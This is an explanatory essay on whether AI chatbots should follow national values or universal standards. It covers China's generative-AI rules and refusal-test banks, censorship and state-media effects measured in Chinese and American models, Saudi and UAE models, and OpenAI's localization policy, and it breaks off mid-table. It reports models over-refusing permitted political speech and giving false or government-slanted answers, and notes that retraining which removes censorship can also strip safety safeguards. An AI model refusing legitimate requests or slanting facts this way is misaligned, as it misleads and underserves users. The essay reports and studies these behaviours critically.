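# Should AI models follow national values or universal standards?

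## The question and the main positions

People in nearly every country use AI chatbots, and the companies that build them must decide whose standards the chatbots should follow. Some governments, companies and scholars hold that a model should follow the values of the country it serves. Others hold that it should follow certain universal standards, above all human rights, wherever its user lives. This dispute is part of AI alignment, the work of getting an AI model to behave according to chosen goals, rules or values.

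An invented example shows how widely the answers can differ. A student in a country that punishes gay sex with prison asks a chatbot whether gay people should have the same rights as everyone else. The chatbot could decline to discuss it, report only the national law, or present the majority religion's teaching as the right answer. It could set out several views with the arguments for each, or answer yes and cite human rights. It could also follow the country's official schoolbooks and tell the student, falsely, that homosexuality is a mental illness.

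A model's answers depend partly on its training text. It learns by predicting words in a very large body of writing, so opinions that are common in that writing tend to appear in its answers. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. According to the Inquirer's *AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech* (2026), the researchers, who published in *Nature* in May 2026, found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, and explained the results by saying that states had already shaped much of the text.

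Developers then adjust the model in post-training, which shapes how it answers and what it refuses. They reward answers that human raters prefer, or train the model to follow a written list of principles. System instructions and output filters are added after training. An operator places the instructions before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, while the filters are separate programs that can block a finished answer. Both are cheap to vary from country to country. Retraining costs more, and the effects of the training text are the hardest to undo.

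### What "local values" can mean

Localization means adapting a model's language, content or behaviour to one country's usage, norms or law, and these adaptations have little in common.

Part of the question concerns language and local knowledge. The Hong Kong company Votee AI sells a model that works in Cantonese. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, Gordon (2026) reports its founder's argument that the city's schools, hospitals and police use Cantonese while AI runs on English and Mandarin. It is hard to find anyone who objects to this kind of adaptation. Moral and religious norms are more contentious. They affect what a model advises about marriage, alcohol, obligations to parents or homosexuality. A third issue, concerning facts and political speech, is whether the model will describe a massacre that the government denies, or help to write a leaflet against the head of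 state. China's legal requirement that generative AI uphold "core socialist values" extends to some of this, and OpenAI has a localization policy on what its adapted versions may change.

The student's question involves more than one of these. Whether gay sex is illegal is a fact, whether it should be is a moral question, and a request for help with a petition to change the law would be political speech. A developer could reasonably adapt the model's tone on the moral question and still refuse to change how it handles the other two.

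"National values" is also ambiguous because it can mean what a population believes or what its government requires. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites Arab Barometer polls from 2018–19 in which between 5% and 26% of people in the surveyed Middle Eastern and North African countries accepted homosexuality. So disapproval there comes from the public and not only from governments. But the polls don't measure support for keeping chatbots silent on the subject, since a person can disapprove of homosexuality and still want a chatbot to answer questions about it.

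People within the same population also disagree a lot. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and compared their answers to a standard values questionnaire. Demographic groups within one culture differed by 0.306 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The participants' own values also differed from what they believed their community expected. When language models played the part of community members, their answers were usually closer to these perceived expectations than to people's own views. The sample covers four Asian cultures, and the researchers do not claim that it mirrors national populations exactly, but the results are a good reason to distrust general claims about what Koreans, for example, believe.

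### Universal standards, and whether they are Western

Universal standards are rules meant to hold in every country. The founding text is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Article 19 gives everyone freedom of opinion and expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information across borders.

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that turned much of the Declaration into binding law, a government may restrict speech only if the restriction passes three tests. A clear law must set it out (legality). It must serve a purpose that the treaty lists, such as protecting other people's rights, national security, public order, public health or morals (legitimate aim). It must also be necessary for that purpose and no broader than the purpose requires (necessity). The student's government could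 cite morals, but the UN committee that monitors the treaty has narrowed that ground, holding that a state cannot draw its idea of public morals from a single tradition alone.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, added a standard specifically for AI in 2021, when its member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation puts human rights and dignity first among its values but also lists diversity and inclusiveness, so both camps can quote it. In a June 2026 report, Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned that governments, platforms and AI companies are together reshaping that freedom, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarizes a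 report from the same month, in which the High Commissioner set out states' duties to people at every stage of an AI system's life. That report centres on human-rights due diligence.

Critics have long objected that these supposedly universal standards are Western. In 1947, while the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was being drafted, the American Anthropological Association asked how it could avoid being a statement of Western European and American values. When the Declaration was adopted in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly over the freedom to change one's religion. The binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is not universal in practice either. China has signed but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined.

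Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, replies in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on the reason for it. One person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, another because these rights are part of a contract between citizen and state, and a third because these rights have a record of preventing harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus".

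The reply works well for protection from violence but less well for the student's question. Gabriel concedes that the most widely supported rights are narrow ones that forbid certain acts and give little further guidance. The Declaration does not mention sexual orientation. The UN committee ruled in 1994 that a law against gay sex breached the treaty, but many governments have never accepted that reading. Gabriel also points out that human rights law chiefly governs how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what it requires of a chatbot.

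### The case for national values

The argument from self-determination is that a people should govern the technology it lives with. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. Belli does not think this requires a country to build everything itself, which most countries cannot do.

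Democratic authority strengthens the argument for national values. Someone writes the principles that a model follows, and *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a society without its own AI constitution is left, at best, with the norms of the leading AI companies. Few people outside the United States had any vote on those norms. But the argument doesn't support the claim of a government that its own people cannot vote out, and even in a democracy it leaves open which level of government should represent the public. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that in India the central government owns the AI infrastructure, while the states often handle cultural and linguistic questions.

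Another concern is cultural survival. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a defensive aim of protecting the nation's "mind", meaning its data, language and cultural production, from domination by outside powers. Indigenous communities use the same reasoning against the state, to withhold their knowledge from federal governments as well as companies.

People can distrust foreign AI suppliers without holding any theory of culture. Votee's founder told Gordon that AI has become too essential to depend on anyone "who can turn it off".

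Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of national AI, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to build it. He told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. "It codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history," he said, according to Nvidia's blog. The Circuit's *Jensen Huang* (2024) called the appearance a strong sales pitch. By October 2026, national AI had become a large business for Nvidia. *I am giving you money!* (Basu, 2026) put the company's investments in Europe at roughly $10 billion and listed national projects from Saudi Arabia to Malaysia. Nvidia now offers governments its chips together with open-weight models, which anyone can run and retrain. Basu concluded that countries seeking independence may end up more reliant than ever on one American company.

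A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong. Its weaker point is the word "your". Huang was speaking to a government minister, and a model that codifies a society's common sense may differ from the one its ministers would commission. Sovereign AI means AI that a state or its institutions own, host or control, which leaves open whose values go into it.

### The case for universal standards

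Gabriel accepts that aligning AI with the principles of justice a society endorses has intuitive appeal, but thinks it can succeed only up to a point. Gabriel argues that governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to determine how AI is used there. Some practices oppress people even when most of the population supports them. A gay student or a dissident may need protection from the local majority, and a chatbot may be one of the few places where they can ask questions.

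Gabriel also doubted that anyone could divide a global technology neatly by country, and some evidence now supports that doubt. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested ten commercial models on requests for political criticism, such as protest flyers and poems. The board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, posed the requests in English as a user in Australia. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and about a third of requests about countries with restrictive ones, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. A user in Australia therefore got less help protesting against the Saudi government than against the British government. The board could not establish the cause, but it suggested biases in the training data and companies' caution about legal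 risk, both of which can affect users across borders.

A separate argument rests on access to facts rather than human rights. Kazeev and Phan want every model to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, they welcome local variation in language, conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. They accept that this standard rules out a great many preferences that people hold.

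Their most useful distinction is between laws that require an omission and laws that compel a false statement. The European "right to be forgotten", for example, requires search engines to drop certain results. They argue that a company can obey such a law if it reads the law as narrowly as it can and tells users that something is missing. If a law compels a false statement, the company must either give up honesty or leave the market. In the student's case, the model could say that local law prevents an answer, but it could not make the claim about mental illness. A rights advocate would still object to the notice, since the student learns only that the subject is forbidden.

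### Positions in between

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to design AI for people whose values differ, instead of building in one set. Gabriel's version seeks principles that people could all accept as fair, rather than trying to find and program the true morality, which people who disagree would experience as domination. Gabriel considers three routes to such principles: existing agreement, such as that on human rights; the principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society; and democratic procedures such as voting. None of the three is fully worked out. A survey of 84 AI ethics codes that Gabriel discusses found agreement on words like "fairness" but real disagreement about what they require, and little participation from Africa or from South and Central America.

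*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. An *Overton* pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the span of opinions that a public finds acceptable. A *steerable* model faithfully follows the perspective someone specifies. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

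In a hypothetical country, 70% of people say the law should not recognize same-sex couples, 20% say it should, and 10% favour some rights short of marriage. A thousand people ask a chatbot whether the law should recognize same-sex couples.

| Form of pluralism | What the 1,000 people receive |
|---|---|
| Overton | 1,000 answers that each explain all three positions |
| Steerable | 1,000 answers that follow whichever view the user or operator has set |
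| Distributional | About 700 answers of "no", 200 of "yes" and 100 of "some rights" |

Suppose that gay people make up 5% of this country and that 96% of them say yes, against 16% of everyone else, which gives the overall 20% (0.05 × 96 + 0.95 × 16). A gay user of the distributional model still has a seven-in-ten chance of hearing "no". If every gay person in the country switched to "no", the model's share of "yes" answers would fall only to about 15%, even though the law affects gay people most. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches a population repeats its common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. They think this kind of model is mainly useful for simulating populations, for instance to try out a survey, which is a very different task from advising a student.

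The other forms can produce the same result. Somebody must decide which answers count as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of public support as one method. If that minimum were 25% in the invented country, only "no" would qualify. With steering, a minority can get answers that fit its own values if users choose the perspective, but if the operator fixes it for a whole country, everyone gets answers that fit the operator's choice.

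Ordinary post-training seems to push models towards the majority answer, or at least towards fewer answers. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from survey responses in Japan and the United States, before and after post-training, on a scale where zero means an identical spread of views. For Google's Gemma model, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans. The distance also rose in nearly all the other pairs they tested. The experiment was small, and the models are now old.

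A model can match a country's overall spread of opinion exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still reproduces the 50–50 national result, but it misstates each group's support for A by 60 percentage points. They also surveyed existing research. Among studies that met their criteria and took a country or region as the reference, they counted seven attempts to steer a model toward a national perspective and ten to match a national spread of opinion, but no tests of whether a model shows the range of views within a country.

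## China's core socialist values requirement

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI, and its rules legally require chatbots to follow national values. The Chinese Communist Party's official list of twelve "core socialist values" dates from 2012 and includes prosperity, democracy, freedom, patriotism and friendship. Many Chinese people may share these values, but "national values" here means what the government requires, since the Party chose the list and the government decides what violates it.

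### From the law to the test

Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers to uphold core socialist values. It also forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to include most public chatbots. Before launch, their providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services did so in 2024. The companies do the censoring, and the CAC checks their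 work and can fine them or shut them down.

Neither article specifies how a chatbot should answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Much of the missing detail is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) in force since November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support registration and testing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft this standard for testing their own services, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

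The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The eight violations of core socialist values are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, "false and harmful information", and anything else the law prohibits. These have little to do with the twelve values themselves, and the list does not require a chatbot to show values such as friendship or democracy. Most governments would want a chatbot to avoid promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, so the dispute with human-rights standards is mainly about the items that cover political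 speech. The discrimination group names gender, age, health and belief but not sexual orientation, although it ends with a catch-all for "other types".

Developers must build banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. A second must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

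An invented model shows how the thresholds work together. Its developer draws the minimum sample from each bank.

| Test | Questions asked | Pass mark | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 24 (8%) | Fail |

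This model fails because it is too cautious. To pass, the developer has to cut the unwanted refusals from 24 to 15 while keeping at least 285 of the 288 wanted ones. The 70 bad answers in the first test all count the same, whether they insult a pensioner or call for the overthrow of the state. The 90% threshold is in the body of the standard, while both refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The translators at Georgetown University also doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Still, a model has to discuss the political system without harming the national image, so developers have a fairly clear incentive to make it repeat the official account, which is probably the safest way to do both.

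Beijing justifies the requirement on safety grounds. According to the standard's introduction, generative AI has brought many new cybersecurity risks, and the country urgently needs safety baselines. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why copyright and subversion are on the same list. Internationally, China argues from sovereignty. This is the self-determination argument again, although China's people cannot vote their government out. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs.

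In December 2025 the CAC also published draft rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft required training data to reflect core socialist values, but it also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user threatens suicide. A supporter of universal standards could accept both protections.

### How companies comply

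Under the standard, a developer must sample each source of training text, such as a website or a public dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer must not use the source. After collection, the developer samples the text again, applies the same limit, and filters what remains. Developers who use foreign text must also balance it with domestic text, and "foreign" includes text from Hong Kong and Taiwan. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which the company Baichuan stopped using questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages.

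Training then shapes what the model refuses. The standard suggests that developers use their test questions to improve the model and then retest it. Developers can therefore train the model to pass the test, and a high score may be weak evidence of how it handles questions outside the question bank.

The service around the model adds another layer of control. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) tested five services in March 2025 with 80 sensitive questions. Each question was written in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and each of the resulting 240 versions was asked five times. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 versions at least once, Moonshot's Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Blocking was somewhat more common in Chinese than in English, but the differences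 between companies were far larger, so if all five were applying the same government's rules, they interpreted them very differently.

The services block at different stages. Some reject a question before it reaches the model, and this blocking was almost perfectly consistent. Others stop after a web search or while the answer is appearing, so a user may see part of a reply before it disappears. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model produced an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, which a filter then replaced with a content warning. Of 349 questions that services blocked at the answer stage, only 29 were blocked at that stage in all five attempts. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found similar behaviour, so the filters also affected users outside China. Ablove and colleagues counted only this visible blocking. Doubao's low figure therefore doesn't show that its model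 answers without restriction, because a model that has learned to refuse or to give the official line produces fewer answers for the filter to block.

### What the models refuse and get wrong

Pan and Xu studied the models' answers rather than the services' filters. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question, generally in 100 separate conversations.

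In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The error rates are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. The rate ranged from about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models, with DeepSeek the highest, and from 6% to 10% for the American models, excluding Meta's Llama models. Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. That could be censorship or an ordinary error by a model trained on too little text about Liu, and Pan and Xu acknowledge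 that their measure cannot always separate the two. Either way, the user is worse off than with a refusal, because nothing in the answer shows that information is missing.

Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether differences in training text, rather than deliberate censorship, might explain the gap. The models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that Baidu's censored search engine covers, the Chinese models refused much less often and the gap narrowed. If weak engineering or different customers were the main cause, the gap should not have narrowed.

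Even so, Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. They compared different companies' models, rather than the same model with and without the rules. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the later Chinese models, which fits the regulatory explanation. But ChatGLM is only one model, and it also came out of a university, which may be why it refused less.

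Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Newer tests have found similar behaviour, however. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, found that some Chinese models recited Beijing's positions when asked about human rights or opposition in other countries. Sometimes the answer did not mention the other country. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added unprompted that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". If the Chinese rules on core socialist values are the cause, they are affecting users in countries such as Ukraine and Estonia, for whom they were not written.

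### Influence through training text

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did not refuse any of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, but a model can answer every question and still favour a government. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* study that compared ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers on democracy, tested for this effect. It distinguishes direct control over a model from the influence a state has by publishing large amounts of its own writing online.

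CulturaX is a public collection of web text of the kind developers use to train models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the wording. A developer who excluded official websites would therefore leave most of the matching documents in the training data.

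To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text moved the model in the same direction, but less. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer rejected that description and called China a democratic country. This is the study's best causal evidence, though it comes from a small, old model previously trained on little Chinese text.

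Researchers outside the big companies cannot rerun a commercial model's training, so Waight and colleagues instead asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Another AI model judged which answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. It picked the Chinese-language answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In a separate test of GPT-3.5, nine human judges, who did not know which answer was which, picked the Chinese-language answer 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it no more often than chance.

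The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, answers in that language tended to be more favorable to the government, relative to answers in English, the less press freedom the country had. This is a correlation, and people in these countries may simply write about their governments differently. The retraining experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation, but it covers only China.

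The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that the pattern holds in current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model tested gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were the most favourable to China in both languages, as would be expected if deliberate control added to the influence of training text.

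Deliberate control and influence through training text need different remedies. A company can turn off a filter or train a model to stop refusing, but there is no version of the Chinese internet to train on that the state hasn't shaped.

### Washington's evidence and its own order

American officials treat the Chinese requirement mainly as a security threat. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek of covertly manipulating its answers to fit propaganda, "as required by Chinese law". When the Commerce Department published its tests of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

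The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the tests and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later measured how many Party talking points Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with, and found about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores cannot be compared with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had changed its question set, but they suggest that English-speaking users of Kimi would see much less of the official line than Chinese-speaking users.

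*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay that argues for restrictions on Chinese models, cites CAISI for the claim that ideological alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model, in both English and Mandarin. CAISI's evaluations are hard to reconcile with that claim. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model, but relatively uncensored in English. Its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give no censorship scores. The essay makes a stronger case for regular public testing than for its claim about the trend.

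The US government also has political requirements. In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

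The order covers government purchases, so an American company that ignores it may lose a federal contract but can sell the same model to everyone else. China's rules cover public use, and a Chinese company that ignores Article 4 cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. The order also does not set up a registration system or protect the government's image from criticism. In both countries, however, officials decide which views count as a distortion. The order could affect people it does not formally cover, because a company that prefers to maintain one model might change it for every customer to keep the federal contract.

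### Whether the restrictions travel

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or trained parameters. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026, and that some of these serve as national or regional models outside China. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals and the effects of its training text, because these are in the weights, but it does not include the filters in the company's chat service.

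Retraining can remove at least some of this censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version answered these questions and was about as good at reasoning as the original. But the company was judging its own product, and a model that no longer refuses to answer may still favour the official account.

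Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a more recent result from a different method. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of questions and found that the censorship had not carried over. The headline overstates the result, because CTGT built a new model and did not change DeepSeek's weights. CTGT also tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to transfer. It designed the new model for financial reasoning, so the model may have seen little political material to imitate.

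Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, found, however, that developers struggled to remove official guidance from Chinese models. "Guidance" is the Party's term for steering public opinion, and it covers what a model emphasizes as well as what it refuses to discuss. This may explain why the findings seem to conflict, since refusals are easy to spot and train away, while a favourable slant can run through thousands of answers that look normal. A developer who tests an adapted model only for refusals could call it uncensored and still pass on the slant.

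Albergotti also sees a risk in the optimistic result, because if outsiders can easily remove Chinese censorship, they can also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks.

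## Gulf models and a ChatGPT for the UAE

In China, officials write the rules and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train the models. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the state owns or backs the leading developers, so it can influence their models without publishing rules. The UAE also buys American AI, and in February 2026 OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government.

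### Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and HUMAIN Chat

ALLaM is a family of Arabic language models. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a state agency that also regulates technology, started the project in 2023 and built several early versions on Meta's Llama 2, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. HUMAIN, a new company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, took over in May 2025. That August it launched a public chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, at first only in Saudi Arabia.

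The chatbot runs on ALLaM 34B, a 34-billion-parameter model. HUMAIN's *Powering the Next Generation of AI* puts the company's Arabic training data at more than 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read, and more than 394,000 books. HUMAIN (2025) announced at the launch that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators then helped refine the model. The company called the model fluent in "Islamic culture, values and heritage".

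HUMAIN did not name the experts in its announcement or explain what "Islamic values" require. The phrase could mean that the model knows the rules of fasting, which would help any Muslim user. It could also mean that the model gives religious advice on alcohol or homosexuality, or treats obedience to a ruler as a religious duty. HUMAIN says the chatbot is for 2 billion Muslims, who disagree about many such questions, so a company owned by one government may be choosing between their answers. HUMAIN's website lists research with titles such as *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture*, which suggests that at least some of the work concerns everyday knowledge more than doctrine.

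The published scores do not clear this up. HUMAIN cites a ranking by the Canadian company Cohere, based on a test of general knowledge, that put ALLaM 34B first among Arabic models "built in the Arab world", a category that excludes ChatGPT. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* describes a test of HUMAIN Chat itself, which consisted of 23 prompts repeated five times each. Three American models scored the 115 answers out of five. The chatbot averaged 4.92 for writing, 4.21 for handling dialects and 4.54 for safety. The test had no category for religion, sexuality or criticism of rulers. The chatbot could earn a high safety score by refusing to help with a crime, so the score does not show how it answers a question about a jailed activist.

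### Warnings about state ownership

The Gulf Centre for Human Rights warned about HUMAIN a month before the chatbot's launch. The group's *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) argued that language models affect how people understand current events and that governments can use them for smear campaigns. The group predicted that without human-rights checks and clear safeguards, investment in HUMAIN would further restrict online debate and activists' work. It also feared that AI would strengthen the surveillance tools that governments in the region already use against journalists and academics.

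Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* repeats Bloomberg's suggestion that HUMAIN Chat might comply with government censorship requests, and treats this as beyond serious doubt. It cites SDAIA's role and Saudi Arabia's record as evidence. Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, gave the country 25 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2024, and the country has jailed a women's rights advocate for more than a decade. These are good reasons to test the chatbot, but they don't show how it answers. A simple first test would be to ask it in Arabic to criticize the Saudi crown prince and several foreign leaders, then compare the answers.

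HUMAIN justifies the project by arguing that other companies have served Arabic speakers poorly. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as "skewed towards Western views" on support pages quoted by Gizmodo. The two arguments don't really conflict, because a chatbot could understand a user from Jeddah much better than ChatGPT does and still mislead that user about the government.

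### Jais and Falcon

The UAE's own models are easier for outsiders to examine. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, released Jais in 2023 with the city's AI university and the American chip company Cerebras. They trained it on more English than Arabic text, partly because good Arabic text is scarce. Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. The first Falcon models, also from 2023, worked mainly in English and other European languages. The institute added an Arabic version in 2025.

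Jais and Falcon are open-weight models, but HUMAIN Chat is a closed service, so outside testers can see only its answers. All three have state backing, so this difference is another reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its owner alone. Published weights make a hidden political slant easier to find if someone tests for it.

### The version for the UAE government

Neither Jais nor Falcon matches the best American models. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT for the UAE. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials confirmed that the government would use this version. It was expected to speak the local dialect fluently and perhaps to restrict some content. OpenAI would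 adapt its existing model through post-training.

The report's most serious claim, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, has the weakest support. It comes from one unnamed person who had worked on the project, and it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

OpenAI has openly stated a narrower concession, under which it would keep offering the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE, adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when a restriction applied. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights might receive only a message that the request breaks the law. Kazeev and Phan would accept such a notice, provided OpenAI interpreted the law as narrowly as it could.

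### What OpenAI promised, and to whom

OpenAI published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as Albergotti's report. OpenAI promised that localization could affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a law forced ChatGPT to omit something, OpenAI would disclose in each affected answer what type of information was missing and why. The policy's example was mild, a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum.

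These promises rest on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is looser than the policy. It bars localization from overriding the Spec's more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI repeated the prohibition in February without that exception, although its promise about legal omissions implies one.

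The larger gap is that some of the Spec's principles protect only people who use OpenAI's own consumer products, while others apply to every use of its models.

| Commitment | ChatGPT for the public | A version for a government or other organization |
|---|---|---|
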